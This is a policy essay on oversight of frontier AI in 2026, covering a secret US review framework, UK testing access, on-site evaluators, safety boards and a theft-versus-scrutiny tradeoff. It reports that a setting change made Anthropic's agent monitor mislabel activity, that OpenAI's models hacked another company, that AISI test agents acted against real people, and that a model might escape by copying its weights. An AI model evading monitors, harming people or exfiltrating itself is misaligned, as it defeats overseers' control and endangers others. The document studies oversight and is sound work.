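A dispute in 2026 showed how current US officials handle information about AI testing. It began with the voluntary review system that President Trump ordered on June 2 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order called for a classified process to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to be covered. Developers of those models could also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who would receive the models before the public.

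There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, because attackers could learn from a detailed hacking test and developers could train their models to do well on it. The rules for taking part are much less sensitive. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials finished the framework by their August 1 deadline but would not publish it, even though only the tests and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

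The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. It argued that the executive branch was deciding which products companies could release, and to whom, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group describing a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

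A week later, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favored the largest companies, since officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the previews (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

By mid-September the government had released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few key documents. On October 30 the government refused to release them, despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

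*White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, summarizes the government's letter. Officials withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total, including the seven-page framework. Most of the other records were messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. The government cited national security, a cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of presidential advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

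The exemption for classified information was one of the grounds for withholding the framework itself, although officials had reportedly said in August that the framework was not classified. They may have classified it later, which the rules allow under strict conditions, or part of it may have been classified all along.

The case shows that secrecy can spread from sensitive tests to the rules governing them, even when no one's weights are at risk. Because it concerns government tests of privately owned models, it cannot show how a state AGI project would treat safety findings. Outside scrutiny of the companies, including METR's reviews, continued over the same months.

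### British access to American models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) normally tests leading models before release. It counts as an outsider because it answers to neither the American companies nor the US government. In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described this as a first. Later that month, reports said AISI would not get OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models either.

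The companies appear to have been following a White House request. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked them not to give the models to British testers until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026), citing the same Politico story, added that Washington also wanted to secure American systems first. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and neither mentions protecting the weights.

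In October the White House reversed its position after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. AISI soon resumed publishing results, and on December 2 it released *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on pre-release testing that included a Claude model.

In August, AISI also disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken action against real people, and it paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) then explained what AISI had changed before resuming most of its work. A government body can therefore handle dangerous models and still publish its mistakes. However, AISI's access to American models now seems to depend on the White House as well as on the companies.

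## Arrangements meant to provide both security and scrutiny

A reviewer who wants to know whether a model is safe has to send it prompts and read its answers. A more thorough reviewer also measures what happens inside the model as it works, or retrains it to see whether hidden behavior appears. Records also matter because they show how the developer trained the model and what has gone wrong since.

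Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that on-site review can be both deeper and safer than remote review. A remote evaluator usually logs in over the internet, and someone who stole the login might be able to copy the weights, remove the model's safeguards or plant a backdoor. On site, the evaluator can work on the developer's computers in a locked room. Lawyers in patent cases already inspect secret source code in a similar way. They read it on the owner's machines, the owner logs each visit, and the lawyers can't take a copy away.

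| What the reviewer does | Can the weights stay inside? | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Queries the model | Yes | Dangerous answers, or enough answers to help train an imitation |
| Examines its internals | Yes, if the software returns only measurements | Details of the model's design |
| Retrains it | Yes, but the site must guard or delete the new copy | Ways to remove its safeguards |
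| Reads training records | Yes | The training methods, which a reviewer can remember |
| Reads incident records | Yes | Gaps in monitoring or security that the developer has not yet fixed |

A cap on outgoing data, as in the SL5 plans, would hardly affect a reviewer, because a 100-kilobyte report is one ten-millionth the size of a terabyte of weights. Controlling what reviewers remember is harder, especially if they overhear conversations unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping reviewers away from other projects, screening their notes and making them wait before they can join a competitor. With strict enough rules, a reviewer could be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor at once.

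A locked room holds few people, however. It suits auditors better than academics, who need other researchers to be able to repeat their experiments.

### Cleared reviewers

If the project is classified, the government can give outside experts security clearances so they can review it, as it has long done with nuclear weapons. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, has advised US agencies since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed secret data on how the plutonium cores of American warheads age and concluded that most types would last at least 100 years. The government released an unclassified summary, which opponents of a large new plutonium factory could cite.

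But the agencies that hire JASON choose its questions, control what it can publish and can stop hiring it. In 2019 the Pentagon ended the contract that supported the group, which survived because the National Nuclear Security Administration took over.

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes adding reviewers with security clearances to the government's voluntary testing system, whose framework remains unpublished. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for which models the system covers and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake.

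Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centers work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Liu considers the added time and cost of an extra assessor manageable because the centers already have secure buildings and technical staff. Federal officials would still make the final decision. Liu also wants the government's standards agency to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive models early.

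The centers would be independent of OpenAI or Google, but much less independent of a state AGI project. If the Defense Department ran the project, it would pay both the builders and the assessors.

If the government chooses who reviews its work, it can choose lenient reviewers, and outsiders cannot judge reviews they are not allowed to see. Congress could reduce the first problem by having an outside body, such as the National Academy of Sciences, nominate the reviewers. It could reduce the second by requiring an unclassified summary of each review by a fixed date, though officials would still decide what to leave out of the summary.

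### A permanent board with access to secret sites

In 1988 Congress created a more durable arrangement for nuclear weapons plants, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Energy Department and its predecessors had policed their own safety for decades, largely in secret, and by the late 1980s contamination and aging reactors had discredited them. The board is an independent agency with up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It has staff with security clearances and stations inspectors at major weapons sites. It can demand documents, summon witnesses and make formal recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. It cannot fine anyone or close a plant.

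The board has published serious criticism of secret facilities. In 2009 it warned that an earthquake and fire at the Los Alamos plutonium building could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the radiation dose in the Energy Department's safety guideline. The board was able to publish this without helping anyone build a bomb. The department accepted the warning and made the building safer. But some planned upgrades were still unfinished more than a decade later, and an AGI project might go through several generations of models in that time.

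The board has to keep classified details out of its public reports, and the Energy Department largely decides which details those are. In 2018 the department also tried to limit what the board sees, issuing an order that let officials withhold documents about decisions that were not yet final and that excluded some facilities altogether. Congress reaffirmed the board's right of access in December 2019. Vacancies can also weaken the board, and in 2025 it had fewer than the three members it needs for a quorum.

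Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US should centralize AGI development, but would give a project's board much more power. Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts whose decisions would be binding. Before training a new model, using it internally or connecting it to more systems, the engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step was safe. They could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

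An internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team would also check the engineers' work. Any member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Employees who disagreed with a decision could take it to a panel outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them.

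Hastings-Woodhouse notes that nobody has tested whether existing whistleblower laws protect people who use such channels. The proposed remedy is for Congress to protect them explicitly and to cover staff who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

A board with a veto could stop a dangerous model even if the public never learned why. But a president determined to beat China could leave its seats empty or fill them with loyalists. Fixed terms offer limited protection. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three members of the board that checks whether counterterrorism programs respect privacy, which left it without a quorum.

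The pressure could become intense, because Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A board that applied the rule strictly would probably have to halt the project, perhaps for a long time.

### Examiners inside private companies

Government examiners work full time at large banks and nuclear power plants. AI companies began hosting outside evaluators in 2026. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. In one case, changing one setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

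A visit to OpenAI that summer was less satisfactory. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days there investigating how OpenAI's models had hacked another company. They could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues recommend permanent teams of evaluators with the same access as employees who do similar work. The teams would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not embarrassing findings, and the evaluators would say whether the missing material affected their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved problems to the company's board and, if that failed, to the government.

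Anthropic's chief executive said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised something similar. However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The report relied on two unnamed people who knew about the talks.

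Anthropic said it let evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but kept a right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, and that reviewers could disclose when it had made large cuts (Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies also choose their evaluators.

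Lawmakers have proposed putting the government in charge instead. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The commerce secretary could block a dangerous model, which would amount to partial state control. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise greater transparency from the companies but do not mention whether evaluators could publish their findings.

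That omission matters because examiners can find a problem without the public hearing about it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. Depositors did not know, because US rules keep such findings confidential. The supervisors had also been too slow to make the bank fix the problems they found.

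Government examiners may also come under political pressure. The Commerce Department's AI testing center is supposed to be independent of the White House, but its staff were recently asked to report informally to an office there, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Two rival bills, the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, would rely on independent organizations to do the checking. The FRONTIER bill introduced in July would require an assessment every six months from an organization licensed by the Commerce Department, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

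Critics have attacked some private evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work (Curi, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five leading AI companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The claim about speed is plausible, but whether government assessment would be more independent depends on how well the law protects the examiners from the White House.

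### Private development with state help and published findings

The government could also help companies protect their weights while requiring them to publish what outsiders learn about safety. Auditors would work inside the companies, while academics and courts would keep the access they have now.

The US had parts of this arrangement by late 2026. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

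- The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the AI companies agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

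The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Mascellino writes that the auditors report to the company's board, and does not mention any reporting to the public. The listed controls deal mostly with what models might do rather than with spies stealing them.

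State laws go further in some respects. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, though this does not make the summaries public.

Supporters of state control would object that this arrangement does too little to prevent theft. Companies would still connect their best models to the internet, hurry to keep up with rivals and rely on help they could refuse. Congress could answer part of this objection by requiring both strong security and public reporting. But companies could not meet SL5 immediately even if a law required it, and a thief might steal the weights first.

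### When extra security is worth the lost scrutiny

State control is better if the harm it prevents by reducing theft is greater than the harm it causes by letting safety flaws go unnoticed:

fall in the chance of theft × harm of a theft > rise in the chance of an uncaught flaw × harm of that flaw

Suppose, using invented numbers, that state control cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 15% but raises the chance of an uncaught flaw from 10% to 16%. The 15-point fall is 2.5 times the 6-point rise, so state control is better only if a flaw does less than 2.5 times the harm of a theft. It would be the better choice if the two were equally harmful, but not if a flaw were ten times worse.

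If a strong board halved the rise in uncaught flaws to 3 points, state control would be better as long as a flaw did less than five times the harm of a theft. Good state help for private companies would weaken the case for state control. If that help let companies cut the chance of theft to 20% without hiding any flaws, a state takeover would lower that chance by only 5 more points, and would be better only if a flaw did less than about 0.8 times the harm of a theft.

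The two risks affect each other, although the formula treats them as separate. A theft can shorten the lead that gives a developer time to be careful. Suppose that when nobody steals the model, the chance of an uncaught flaw is 10% for the companies and 16% for the state project, and that a theft adds 10 points because the developer then rushes. This raises the companies' average risk by 3 points (30% of 10) but the state project's by only 1.5 (15% of 10). The gap between them narrows from 6 points to 4.5, and the break-even ratio rises from 2.5 to about 3.3, which favors state control.

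Secrecy can also hide security failures. Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had obtained a key to its models, and fewer outsiders would be able to give such a tip about a classified project. If hidden weaknesses meant that state control reduced the risk of theft only to 22%, the break-even ratio would fall to about 1.5, even counting the effect of theft on caution.

A safety flaw can even cause a theft. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful model might escape human control by copying its weights out of the developer's computers. Guards and background checks are aimed at people, so catching this danger in time would depend partly on reviewers who test the model's behavior.
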